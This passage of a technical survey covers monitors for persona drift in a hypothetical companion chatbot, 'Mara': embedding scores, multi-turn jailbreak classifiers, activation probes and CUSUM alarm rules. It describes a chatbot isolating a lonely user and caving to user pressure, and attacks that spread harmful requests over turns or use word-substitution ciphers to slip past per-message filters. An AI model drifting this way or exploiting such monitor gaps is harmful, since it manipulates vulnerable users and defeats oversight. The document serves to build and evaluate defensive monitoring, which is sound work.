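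2. Take the three closest wanted sentences and calculate the weighted mean of their cosines, (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃), where *c* is a cosine and *w* the weight of that sentence. Every weight starts at 1.
3. Do the same for the three closest unwanted sentences.
4. Subtract the unwanted mean from the wanted mean.

A high score is good. Compass raises an alarm if the score is below −0.032, or if any unwanted sentence matches the prompt at 0.538 or more.

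Suppose the closest wanted sentences match a prompt at 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, and the closest unwanted ones at 0.56, 0.53 and 0.50. With equal weights, the means are 0.50 and 0.53, so the score is −0.03. The first rule doesn't fire because the score is just above −0.032. The second rule fires because the unwanted match of 0.56 is above 0.538.

Wang averages three matches because a single match is too noisy, yet the second rule lets a single match raise the alarm. Users can mark an alarm as right or wrong, which multiplies the weight of the unwanted sentence that triggered it by 1.1 or 0.7. But the second rule, as Wang states it, ignores these weights, so a badly chosen sentence could keep causing false alarms no matter how often users mark them as wrong.

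Wang reports accuracy as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen case of drift a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a detector gives three drifted conversations scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two normal ones 0.5 and 0.2. The drifted conversation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUC measures only how well the detector ranks cases, not its false-alarm rate, which depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

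On 100 synthetic prompts, half of them labelled as deviations, Compass improved from an AUC of 0.51 to 0.92 in four steps. Its original reference sentences were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", which don't resemble prompts a user would type. Replacing them with concrete first-person sentences raised the AUC to 0.79. Averaging the top three matches added almost nothing, and switching to a multilingual embedding model raised the AUC to 0.84.

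The last step, to 0.92, wasn't tested fairly, because Wang looked at the prompts that Compass had misclassified, rephrased ten of them as unwanted reference sentences and ran the same test again. Wang acknowledges that 0.92 doesn't estimate performance on new prompts. It is fairer to compare 0.84 with the 0.75 that the same embedding model achieved with a generic list of keywords. The difference suggests that writing the sentences carefully helps moderately.

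The abstract also gives an AUC of 0.83 on held-out prompts from real coding sessions, labelled by a Gemini model. This figure is provisional, because the results are marked as still to come in the section that describes the test. The test also excludes prompts that Gemini labelled neutral, which a live detector would have to handle. All of these results come from the tool's maker, and so far the tool has been used only by its authors and in a small private deployment.

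Wang also tested whether the alarms help. Six models answered 20 risky prompts with and without the alarm text, and a seventh model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on four kinds of caution. The average rose from 0.830 to 0.840, a difference that could easily be chance. Resistance to invented agreements rose from 0.800 to 0.871, which was significant at the 5% level. But with four such comparisons, the chance that at least one would be significant by luck is roughly one in five.

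For a companion, the main limitation is that Compass does not analyze the replies. It can detect that a user's request resembles a known mistake, but if Mara told the user at turn 70 that nobody else understands them, the score would not change. An operator could apply the same arithmetic to Mara's replies, with unwanted sentences such as "I'm the only one who really gets you" and wanted ones such as "I'm glad you have a friend you can call". Wang's experience suggests writing these sentences in Mara's voice. It is unclear whether an embedding model would reliably separate the two kinds, because both are warm remarks about friendship.

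### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

*DeepContext* (2026) points out that when an attacker spreads a harmful request over several turns, the latest message doesn't contain enough information to be judged on its own. It proposes replacing message-by-message scoring with a detector that keeps a running memory of the conversation.

Four other detectors from 2026 use the history in different ways. Hu and colleagues trained a classifier on messages from both sides. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) tests a classifier on the user's accumulated messages alone. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) measures the path that both sides' messages trace through embedding space. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that needs the model's activations, so an operator who sees only text can't use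 it, but the paper has the most careful measurements of how early an alarm can fire.

| Detector | Reads | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Both sides | 92.1% | 2.8% | Tested on complete conversations |
| Qiu and Li | User's messages | 95.8% | 22.0% | Can fire at any turn |
| Ozmen and Majumdar | Both sides | 66–69% of successful attacks, from six turns | No harmless conversations in the test | Weak signal after two turns |
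| Yan and colleagues | Activations | 89–92% | 6.6–8.0% | 1.06–1.20 turns before the model complies |

The test sets differ too much for the table to rank the detectors.

Qiu and Li's method resembles Compass, except that it learns its reference points from examples. They train an embedding model to place harmful and harmless texts further apart, group each class into clusters and use the centre of each cluster as a prototype. Let *d*ₕ be the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) from a new text to the nearest harmful prototype, and *d*_b the distance to the nearest harmless one. The score is

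*p* = exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) ÷ [exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) + exp(−*d*_b/*T*)],

where *T* sets how sharply the score responds to a difference in distance. If *d*ₕ is 0.3, *d*_b is 0.5 and *T* is 0.1, then *p* is 0.88.

One experiment gives direct evidence that reading the conversation history helps a detector. The detector flagged 51% of the harmless conversations (168 of 328) when it scored each user message alone. Scoring everything the user had written so far reduced that to 22% (72 of 328) and lowered the share of missed attacks from 6.3% to 4.2%. The attacks all used word-substitution ciphers, in which a user replaces forbidden words with innocent ones, so earlier messages may matter more here than in most conversations. About half the harmless conversations were also designed to contain toxic vocabulary.

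Even so, interrupting one harmless conversation in five would ruin a companion service. The false-alarm rate is high partly because the detector flags a conversation if any turn crosses the threshold, so every turn adds another chance of error. A conventional classifier built on the same embeddings flagged every conversation, harmless or not.

Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler report far fewer false alarms. Their classifier has two stages. An encoder summarizes each message separately, and a smaller network then relates the summaries to one another, using individual words when needed. This takes much less computation than processing the conversation as one text, because a transformer compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every other. For 24 messages of 256 tokens, each layer makes 37.7 million comparisons if the messages form one text, but 1.6 million if the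 encoder processes them separately. The second stage adds comparatively little computation, but replacing it with a simple average of the summaries lowered the share of attacks caught from 92.1% to 75.6% and raised false alarms from 2.8% to 4.6%.

The results are strong, but they depend on a benchmark in which 42% of the conversations were attacks. If only 1% were, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 92 correct alarms and 277 false ones in every 10,000 conversations.

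The classifier also has difficulty with long companion conversations because it keeps only the latest 24 messages, or 12 exchanges. At turn 85 of Mara's conversation, those messages would go back only to about turn 74, long after she began to drift, so the classifier would have no record of how she behaved at the start.

### How early the alarm comes

Hu and colleagues define a measure of early detection, but their main results all come from complete conversations. Yan and colleagues focus on timing. The detection lead is *c* − *t*, where *c* is the turn at which the model first complies with the harmful request and *t* is the turn of the first alarm. For example, an alarm at turn 5 followed by compliance at turn 6 has a lead of 1.

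SafeDream computes a risk score from the activations just before each reply and combines the scores over many turns. When the combined score is borderline, it simulates eight attacks and eight harmless continuations, each three turns long. If the simulated attacks raise the risk much more than the harmless continuations do, it raises an alarm early. Without the simulations, its warning lead time on the main benchmark fell from 1.11 turns to 0.53.

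On the same benchmarks, five guard models that judged each turn separately fired late, with average leads between −0.07 and −0.89. Some of this delay is unavoidable, since a filter that looks for harmful replies can't fire until there is one. SafeDream's performance also depended heavily on the order of the turns, and shuffling them lowered its AUC from 0.908 to 0.633.

The lead depends heavily on what counts as compliance. Yan and colleagues date compliance from the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers label harmful. If one classifier is enough, SafeDream's alarm comes an average of 1.53 turns after compliance. If all three have to agree, it comes an average of 1.54 turns before. Mara's operator also has to decide what counts as harm. An alarm at turn 80 is early if only encouraging self-harm counts, but very late if isolating the user counts too.

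Early warning is also easy to overestimate, as Ozmen and Majumdar found with their own detector. They generated 7,525 attacks on four models, using another model as the attacker, and tried to tell successful attacks from failed ones using measures such as how far and how directly each conversation moved through embedding space. The detector first reached an AUC of 0.99, but nearly all of that came from conversation length. Failed attacks ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average, so the classifier could tell them apart by counting turns. When the researchers compared only the first six turns of 2,926 conversations, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

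The detector reached an AUC of 0.61 from the first two turns alone, whereas Llama Guard 4, a content filter, was at chance with the first four. But 0.61 is far too weak to justify switching a companion into safe mode. The test set also contained no harmless conversations, so the results don't indicate how often the detector would interrupt ordinary users.

Builders of drift detectors can easily confuse drift with conversation length. If their examples of drift come from turn 100 and their normal examples from turn 10, a classifier may score well just by recognising long conversations. They should compare drifted and undrifted conversations of the same length.

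### Drift without an attacker

Jailbreak detectors may miss unintended drift because of how researchers label the training data. Hu and colleagues label a conversation as a jailbreak if a reply contains harmful content that the user obtained through adversarial manipulation, and as safe otherwise. Mara's user is confiding in her, not manipulating her, so the conversation would count as safe even if Mara encouraged self-harm at turn 85, and a perfect detector for that task would not flag it.

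Detectors that read only the user's messages have even less evidence. From turn 40 to turn 70, Mara's user writes about feeling lonely and misunderstood, which is ordinary for a companion service. When a persona fades into the default Assistant, the user's messages show no sign of an attack either. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* adds that this fading can happen in a friendly conversation, and that training may worsen it by rewarding replies that users expect and approve of.

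A classifier can also raise false alarms. People often open up gradually, and a classifier may mistake a conversation that becomes more personal with each turn for slow escalation. Hu and colleagues included harmless conversations that grow longer and more complex to reduce such errors, but these differ from conversations with a user in distress. False alarms would be especially harmful there because they would take the companion away when the user is most vulnerable.

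The evidence on this gap is mostly indirect. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* argues that existing safety systems concentrate on overt harms and rarely address the early stages of an unhealthy attachment. *The Assistant Axis* found the most drift in therapy and philosophy conversations, which are not what jailbreak datasets collect. Neither study measured how much unintended drift an attack detector misses, and none of the four detectors in the table was tested for this. Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT are one of the few real cases of such drift that anyone has run text classifiers on.

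Text detectors might do better if they analyzed the content of the replies. The simple feature counts that Ding and colleagues used detected drift in coding sessions where nobody was attacking the model, and they take almost no compute. But they measure the manner of the replies, which hardly changes as Mara drifts.

For Mara, a judge that reads both sides of the conversation and has her system prompt is therefore a better starting point than a jailbreak classifier. The operator could test both on the same simulated conversations, where she isolates some distressed users and supports others well, and have people mark the turn at which she first leaves her persona. The test would measure the difference between the two detectors, including how many distressed but well-supported users each would interrupt.

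## Detecting drift from a model's internal activity

Detectors that read only text struggle with Mara because her voice barely changes between turn 40 and turn 70. Whoever hosts the model can also read its activations. If these shift when Mara stops supporting the user and starts isolating them, a detector could detect the change even though her words stay warm. Activations carry information about which character a model is presenting, but it is less clear how much of that information a good text detector would miss.

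### From two averages to a running score

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called activations. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the list has 1,536 numbers. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, where a character trait often corresponds to a direction.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced such directions for character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses their method for 53 traits.

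1. Instruct the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and collect its replies to a set of questions.
2. Instruct it not to show the trait, and collect replies again.
3. At a chosen layer, average the activations over all the tokens of each reply.
4. Take the mean over the replies that show the trait and subtract the mean over those that don't.

The result is the persona vector, *v*. A new reply's score is the projection (*h*·*v*)/|*v*|, where *h* is the average of the reply's activations, computed in the same way, and |*v*| is the length of *v*. If activations had only two numbers, and replies with the trait averaged (4, 5) and those without it (1, 1), then *v* would be (3, 4), with a length of 5. A new reply that averaged (2, 3) would have a projection of (2 × 3 + 3 × 4)/5 = 3.6. The averages with and without the trait would project to 6.4 and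 1.4, so the new reply would fall slightly below their midpoint.

Repeating this after every reply gives a running score. It takes very little compute, because the model has already computed the activations and the detector only has to multiply and add. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) scores replies this way while models play economic games, though it doesn't divide by the length, which changes only the scale. It also has a second model rate each reply for the trait and records the player's decision. These are sensible precautions because nobody can check the score by eye.

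In the best-known monitoring result from *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues showed, according to *The Assistant Axis*, that the vectors can detect changes in behaviour caused by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) says the method can also monitor shifts during deployment. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested something closer to an assigned persona. A Claude Haiku model wrote system prompts that called for a trait at five levels of strength, with five prompts per level, and the persona scores rose roughly in line with the level. The score therefore differs between a slightly sycophantic persona and a very sycophantic one. But the test varied the instructions, so it doesn't show whether the score would detect drift in Mara, whose instructions are the same at turn 70 as at turn 1.

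### Building the Assistant Axis

A persona vector measures one trait, so the builder has to guess in advance how the chatbot will go wrong. *The Assistant Axis* avoids the guess by measuring departure from the default Assistant in any direction. The researchers drew up 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, from editor and gamer to ghost and oracle. They wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, and so collected 1,200 replies per role. A judge model labelled how fully each reply played its role, and the researchers dropped replies that weren't in character. They averaged the activations of the remaining replies into a vector for each role. They also collected 1,200 replies from the model as its ordinary self. The axis is then

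*v* = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles).

A high projection means that the model is close to the default Assistant, and drift shows up as a fall.

One could define such a difference for any two groups, so some evidence is needed that this one reflects something real. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors varied most. In all three models (Gemma, Qwen and Llama), the direction with the most variation ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as consultants and reviewers. The roles' positions along it were highly correlated between models, at above 0.92. The default Assistant was within 3% of the range from one end of this direction, but well inside the range on the next nine. The axis built from averages points in a similar direction to the first, with a cosine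 above 0.71 at each model's middle layer.

The direction also affects behaviour and does not merely correlate with the persona. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

Still, the axis captures only part of the model's internal activity. On ordinary chat replies, all the persona directions together accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest presumably reflects subject matter and grammar. The researchers also doubt that a single straight line can represent everything about the Assistant.

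### Drift along the axis

To observe drift, the researchers had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the users. Each pairing of simulator and target model produced 100 conversations in each of the four domains, from five invented users with 20 topics each. Conversations ran for up to 15 turns, and the target model received no system prompt. The researchers averaged the target model's activations at each turn across the conversations and projected the averages onto the axis.

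The models stayed within the Assistant's normal range in writing and coding conversations but ended up much further away in therapy-like and philosophical ones. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulators, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one simulated user. The curves are averages, so they do not show whether a single conversation drifts gradually or suddenly.

The missing system prompt matters more for a companion. The models in the study started as the default Assistant, but Mara would probably start far from the Assistant end of the axis, since the traits least like the Assistant include "flippant" on Qwen and Llama and "romantic" on Gemma. Her operator could try two methods that the study didn't test. One is to record her usual projection over many ordinary chats and look for departures from it. The other is to build a new direction from replies in which Mara supports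 a lonely user and replies in which she isolates one.

The researchers suggest that the projection could measure drift live in deployed systems, but they leave building such an alarm to future work. There is therefore no detection rate or false-alarm rate to compare with those of the text classifiers.

### The score follows the last message

To find out what moves the projection, the researchers took 15,000 user messages per target model, computed an embedding of each with a small separate model, and fitted a linear formula to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance (R²) in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous reply.

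These two results are consistent if the position depends mainly on what the user has just asked. Messages within a conversation tend to resemble one another, so the position changes little from turn to turn, and much of the change is noise. On this reading, the model is responding to each question rather than gradually deteriorating. The researchers note, however, that the latest message also depends on everything that came before. A user who has spent 60 turns confiding in Mara writes a different message from one who has just arrived.

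In one of their test conversations, Qwen's projection fell and then recovered. It dropped when a user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and fell further when the user asked about the broker's background. It rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these, the projection was back in the Assistant's range. Qwen had consistently complied with harmful requests before, but now refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

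This makes a single reading unreliable. A low one may show only that the user said something emotional, so an alarm based on it would interrupt people for confiding in their companion. The score may also look healthy for a turn and then fall again, for example if Mara's user breaks off at turn 75 to ask how long to boil an egg.

The result also makes it less clear that the activations are worth reading. An embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters, given one user message, could predict more than half of the variation in the projection. Some of that success must come from telling coding from therapy, which is easy. But an operator who only wants to know whether a conversation has become risky could learn much of that from the text. The case for activations rests on the remaining quarter to half of the variation, and it would be worth checking whether that part predicts harmful replies.

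### Angels and demons

A model can move away from the Assistant without becoming dangerous, so the researchers tested how closely the two are related. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and recorded the projection of each opening reply. They then followed each reply with each of 440 harmful requests, such as one for ransomware strategies, and counted how often the model gave a harmful answer.

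The correlation between the opening projection and the rate of harmful answers had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate between openings. Much of the rest depends on which character the model has become. An angel and a demon lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. The axis can't separate them because it measures how unlike the Assistant a character is, and both are very unlike it.

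Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, so a high projection is fairly reassuring, but a low one means only that the model could be playing almost any character. For an operator whose baseline is the default Assistant, that is enough to justify a closer look, perhaps by a judge model that reads the conversation. For Mara, a low projection is much less useful, since a good companion and a possessive one may have the same score. The experiment also measured harm as compliance with plainly harmful requests. On whether the projection predicts emotional manipulation, the study has only a few case studies, including one in which Qwen's projection fell slowly as it promised an isolated user exclusive companionship.

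### Watching a single reply

If a reply is itself harmful, scoring it after it is finished is too late. Two other methods read the activations token by token while the model is still generating the reply. Both use a limit on harmful content, rather than a persona, as their baseline.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *TrajGuard* that a disguised harmful request can look ordinary in the model's activations until the model begins to answer it. They first map two regions, using 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions. TrajGuard then operates on each new token as the model generates it.

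1. At eight selected layers, measure the distance from the current activations to the centre of the harmless region, and subtract the distance to the centre of the harmful one. (The distances allow for how widely each region spreads.) A token at distance 9 from the harmless centre and 4 from the harmful one scores 5.
2. Average the scores over the latest eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers.
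3. Blend the result with the previous running score, so that one odd token has little effect.
4. If the running score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, pause and ask a judge model whether the reply so far is harmful.
5. If the judge finds harm, end the reply. Otherwise, reset the score and let the model continue.

Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard on four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with 12 kinds of jailbreak. Depending on the model, the attacks succeeded 52% to 75% of the time without a defence and 2% to 10% of the time with TrajGuard, which gives the average defence rate of 95% in the abstract. With Qwen3Guard, a text filter that read only the prompts, they succeeded 7% to 9% of the time. TrajGuard's advantage in stopping attacks is therefore small, and on Mistral-7B the filter did slightly better.

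TrajGuard's larger advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. On harmless questions that sound sensitive, it added 1.5 percentage points to the share refused, while Qwen3Guard added 12.4. It was also faster, adding 5.2 milliseconds per token compared with 42.8. The low false-alarm rate depends largely on the judge, which reads text. When Liu and colleagues removed the judge and relied on activations alone, false alarms on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 points instead of 1.0. The activations are best seen here as a low-compute way to decide when to run the more compute-intensive judge, which ran on 6% of ordinary instructions.

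TrajGuard usually interrupted an attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but took about 86 for one that wraps the request in nested stories. Many chatbots show text as they write it, so the user might have read a sentence or two by then. An operator could hold back the first few dozen tokens of each reply, which would cause a short delay.

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, try to detect harmful text before the model generates it. Their idea comes from the same branch of control engineering as the recoverable region in Simplex, but they look for the opposite of that region, the set of states from which the system will fail without intervention. Here, a state is the model's activations at layer 20, and failure is offensive text.

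Karnik and Bansal begin with a text classifier that gives the probability *c* that the reply so far is offensive, and define a safety margin of 0.5 − *c*. A negative margin means failure. The value of a state is the lowest margin the reply will reach from that point on. Suppose *c* is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 at four successive points in a reply. The margins are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3, so the value is −0.3 at all four points, and a perfect monitor would warn at the start, while the text still looked fine. Because the value depends on text that hasn't been written yet, they train a small network to estimate it from the activations.

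The version of the network that learns from every point in a reply warned 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. On Llama2-7b, it caught 98% of the offensive replies but also flagged 25% of the harmless ones. A simpler version, which learns only from how each reply ends, caught 96% and wrongly flagged 16%. On one test set, about 14% of Llama2-7b's replies were offensive. At that rate, the first version would raise roughly 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones per 1,000 replies, and the second would raise 135 and 138.

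According to the method's theory, an alarm means that failure is inevitable, but the model would have finished many of the flagged replies harmlessly. The theory also assumes that the model always picks its most likely next token. Chatbots usually pick with some randomness, so the same state can lead to different endings.

Seven to ten tokens is enough for software to stop a sentence, but not to warn where a conversation is heading. Neither method would help with Mara as it stands, because she says nothing offensive and her reply at turn 70 doesn't resemble the answer to a malicious instruction. An operator would have to supply examples of isolating and supportive replies, then rebuild the regions or retrain the network.

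### Learning the wording of the pressure

Any such retraining can fail in a way that is hard to notice. The activations contain traces of everything the model has read, including the user's latest message, so a probe (a simple formula fitted to activations) may detect how users write when a chatbot tends to drift rather than whether this chatbot is drifting.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, examined a simple case of giving way to a user. A model answers a trivia question correctly, the user objects, and the model either keeps its answer or switches to a wrong one. The user objects by expressing doubt, claiming expertise, expressing distress, or appealing to what other people think. For each of eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Aamir and Bin Adil took the activations just before the second answer and subtracted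 the mean for cases where the model held firm from the mean for cases where it went on to cave.

As a check on the procedure, they also looked for a direction that separates conversations containing an objection from those without one, and found one that did so perfectly on all eight models (AUC 1.000). The direction for caving was much weaker. Its AUC was below 0.70, the minimum they had set in advance, on every model under 7 billion parameters, and its highest value was 0.778, on Qwen2.5-7B. The activations therefore showed reliably whether the user was applying pressure, but predicted only moderately well whether the model would yield.

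A careless builder could easily train a probe that detects pressure from the user instead of drift in the persona. Suppose the operator trains a probe on 100 conversations where a user begs Mara to say she is all they need and she gives in, and on 100 calm conversations where she behaves well. The probe could separate the two sets perfectly by detecting the begging. Once deployed, it would flag every conversation where a user begs, including those where Mara responds well.

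Even the direction for caving has this problem. Aamir and Bin Adil compared outcomes within the same question so that the probe couldn't simply learn which questions are hard. But each model was given each form of pressure only once per question, so in all 1,499 matched pairs, the objection the model caved to used a different form of pressure, and so different wording, from the one it resisted. On Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of the first layer's attention heads (the units that relate tokens to one another) separated the two outcomes better than their chance thresholds, compared with 25% in the middle layers. The first layer has barely begun to process the text and can't yet contain a decision about whether to cave, so at least part of that separation must come from the wording.

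Aamir and Bin Adil have two decent reasons not to conclude that the direction reflects only wording. First, they computed a separate direction for each form of pressure, so that wording could vary only between paraphrases, and the directions were all broadly similar. The agreement was modest on Qwen2.5-7B, with cosines from 0.10 to 0.50, and they added this check after seeing the data. Second, when they removed the direction from Qwen2.5-7B's activations while it answered, the share of correct answers it gave up fell from 17.8% to 13.0%. The same operation had no detectable effect on Llama 3.1 8B, where the AUC was 0.710. The direction on Qwen2.5-7B therefore seems to play some part in caving, though it also reflects wording to an unknown degree.

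Small samples can also make a direction look more predictive than it is. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), an earlier study by the same two researchers, first found a direction with an AUC of 0.81 using 52 replies to 13 questions. On questions left out of the calculation, the AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. With 1,536 numbers per reply and only 52 replies, some direction will separate almost any two groups.

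Mara's operator can guard against both illusions. The operator should test the probe on conversations from users whose other conversations weren't used to build it. The operator can also put an identical final message after many different histories and check whether the score still separates the replies in which Mara isolates the user from those in which she doesn't. If the score depends only on the final message, it will be the same every time.

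### Access, recalibration and newer models

Reading activations requires access to the model's weights or the cooperation of the company that runs it. That company could run the detector and send the score to operators who see only text.

The directions don't transfer from one model to another, because the same position in the list of activations means something different in each. Repeating the full procedure for the Assistant Axis takes about 330,000 role-playing replies per model, before the judge discards any. Liu and colleagues expect TrajGuard's regions to need periodic recalibration too, for new kinds of attack and for specialised subjects such as medicine and law. Fine-tuning can shift a model along persona vectors, so it would be prudent to recalibrate after every update.

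The software used to read a model's activations can also disrupt the model's behavior. To read and edit activations, Aamir and Bin Adil ran the models in a research tool instead of the faster program they used for ordinary replies. Llama 3.1 8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of cases in the research tool, compared with under 1% in the ordinary program with identical weights. A builder should confirm that the chatbot still behaves normally with the detector attached.

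Most of the evidence comes from older models. The Assistant Axis notes that none of its three models was a frontier model, and that all three ran without the extended reasoning that many newer products use. Karnik and Bansal included OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is newer, but tested it only for offensive language. Their better-informed monitor first flagged its offensive replies at around the 12th token, and their simpler one at around the 29th.

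For personas, the closest thing to a test on a newer model is "*Many Are My Names*" by Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026). It studies Gemma 3 4B and checks the main findings on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of active features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They compared the default Assistant with four assigned personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog.

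The personas kept much of the Assistant. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona. The Assistant was most like the teacher in style but most like the robot in the features linked to its identity and habits. A single number for distance from the Assistant hides these differences. It may also fail to show the start of Mara's drift if siding with the user against their friends begins as an exaggerated form of the validation the Assistant offers everyone.

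Danilov and colleagues also found features that mark what they call immersive simulation, in which the model writes as the character instead of as an assistant describing one. One of these features was active in 4% of the Assistant's samples, 45% of the teacher's and at least 97% of those for the other three personas. It would be a poor alarm for a companion, which may be immersed from its first line, but it looks more promising for detecting drift from the default Assistant. It became active in 23% of one group of samples in which the user expressed stress, and the Assistant sometimes responded to strong emotion with theatrical language and unrequested stage directions.

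In longer conversations, Gemma switched to this state immediately after an emotional message, while Llama drifted into it over several turns. An operator who moves Mara to another model would therefore have to find the new directions and measure again how quickly she drifts.

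## Deciding when to switch and when to switch back

A detector produces a score after every turn, and a decision rule determines when the scores trigger an alarm. The simplest rule triggers an alarm whenever one score crosses a threshold. That may be enough to stop a single blatant reply, but it works badly over a conversation as long as Mara's.

### False alarms over 100 turns

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent. A harmless conversation of 100 turns has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of passing without a false alarm, so about 63% of such conversations contain at least one false alarm. To interrupt only 5% of them, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless turn in 2,000.

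In practice, the detector's errors are unlikely to be independent. A user who writes emotionally may trigger repeated false alarms, while one who asks for recipes triggers none. The false alarms then affect fewer conversations than independent errors would, but they fall mostly on emotional users, whom a companion service should least want to interrupt.

Drift may also be rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 drifts, and that the detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, this time counting whole conversations. Among 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 that drift and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 that don't, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms would be right. If it wrongly flagged 63% of the conversations that don't drift, as the first detector did, about one alarm in 700 would be right.

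These inputs are illustrative, and published drift rates vary widely with the baseline used to define drift. In the study of a voice assistant for older adults' care, 160 of 449 sessions (36%) contained some drift. At that rate, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. But the study counted any departure from the session's procedure as drift, which is far more common than a companion turning a user against their friends. An operator can estimate its own rate by having people read a random sample of conversations, including some that raised no alarm. The sample has to be large, since at a rate of 1 in 1,000, 3,000 conversations would contain only about three cases.

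### How many wrong alarms are worth it

An alarm that is right 8% of the time can still be useful. It causes about 11.5 wrong switches for every right one, which is worthwhile if a right switch prevents more than 11.5 times the harm that a wrong switch causes. Switching is worthwhile when the probability of drift exceeds *W*/(*W* + *M*), where *W* is the harm of a wrong switch and *M* is the harm that a right switch prevents. If *M* is 50 times *W*, the system should switch when the probability of drift exceeds about 2%. The threshold therefore depends on how disruptive safe mode is.

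An operator can also respond in stages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) lists a warning, added friction, a log entry for auditors and a stricter policy as possible responses to a high score. The first stage could be a second, slower check. If a judge model confirms 90% of the right alarms above and 5% of the wrong ones, 81 right alarms and 50 wrong ones remain, so 62% of the remaining alarms are right. This only works if the judge makes different mistakes from the detector. If both misclassify sadness as drift, the second check removes few of the wrong alarms.

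### Adding up weak evidence

From turn 40, each of Mara's replies may be only slightly worse than it should be, so no single score need cross the threshold. A standard way to accumulate such weak evidence is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t*−1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*).

Here *x*(*t*) is the drift score at turn *t*, and *k* is an allowance that the rule subtracts every turn. The sum starts at 0, and the alarm fires when it rises above *h*. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 3, five rising scores give the following result.

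| Turn | Score *x* | *x* − *k* | Sum *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.9: alarm |

An isolated score of 2.5, higher than any in the table, would raise the sum only to 2.0, and ordinary scores would then bring it back down. The floor at zero prevents a long run of good turns from delaying the alarm. Without it, 39 good turns with a score of 0 would take the sum to −19.5, and Mara's later scores would have to raise it all the way back up before the alarm could fire.

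The sum also shows roughly when the drift began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which applies the rule to single prompts, describes the usual estimate as the last time the sum reset to zero before the alarm. In the table, the sum is last at zero after turn 1, so the change probably began at turn 2. In Mara's case, the operator could use such an estimate to decide which turns to distrust.

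### The price in delay

A higher *h* prevents more false alarms but delays correct ones. The next table gives figures from a standard approximation for *k* = 0.5, assuming that harmless scores are independent from turn to turn and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| *h* | Harmless 100-turn conversations flagged | Average delay if drift raises scores by 1 | Average delay if drift raises scores by 0.6 |
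|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 6 turns | 13 turns |
| 5 | 10% | 10 turns | 26 turns |
| 8 | 0.5% | 16 turns | 50 turns |

The threshold of 3 in the worked example would interrupt more than half of all harmless conversations. A threshold of 8 nearly eliminates false alarms, but it can delay the alarm too long. If Mara's drift raises her scores by only 0.6 from turn 40 onward, the alarm comes at about turn 90, after the user has hinted at self-harm. Her operator therefore needs a separate rule that can respond to a single message about self-harm, even when the sum is low.

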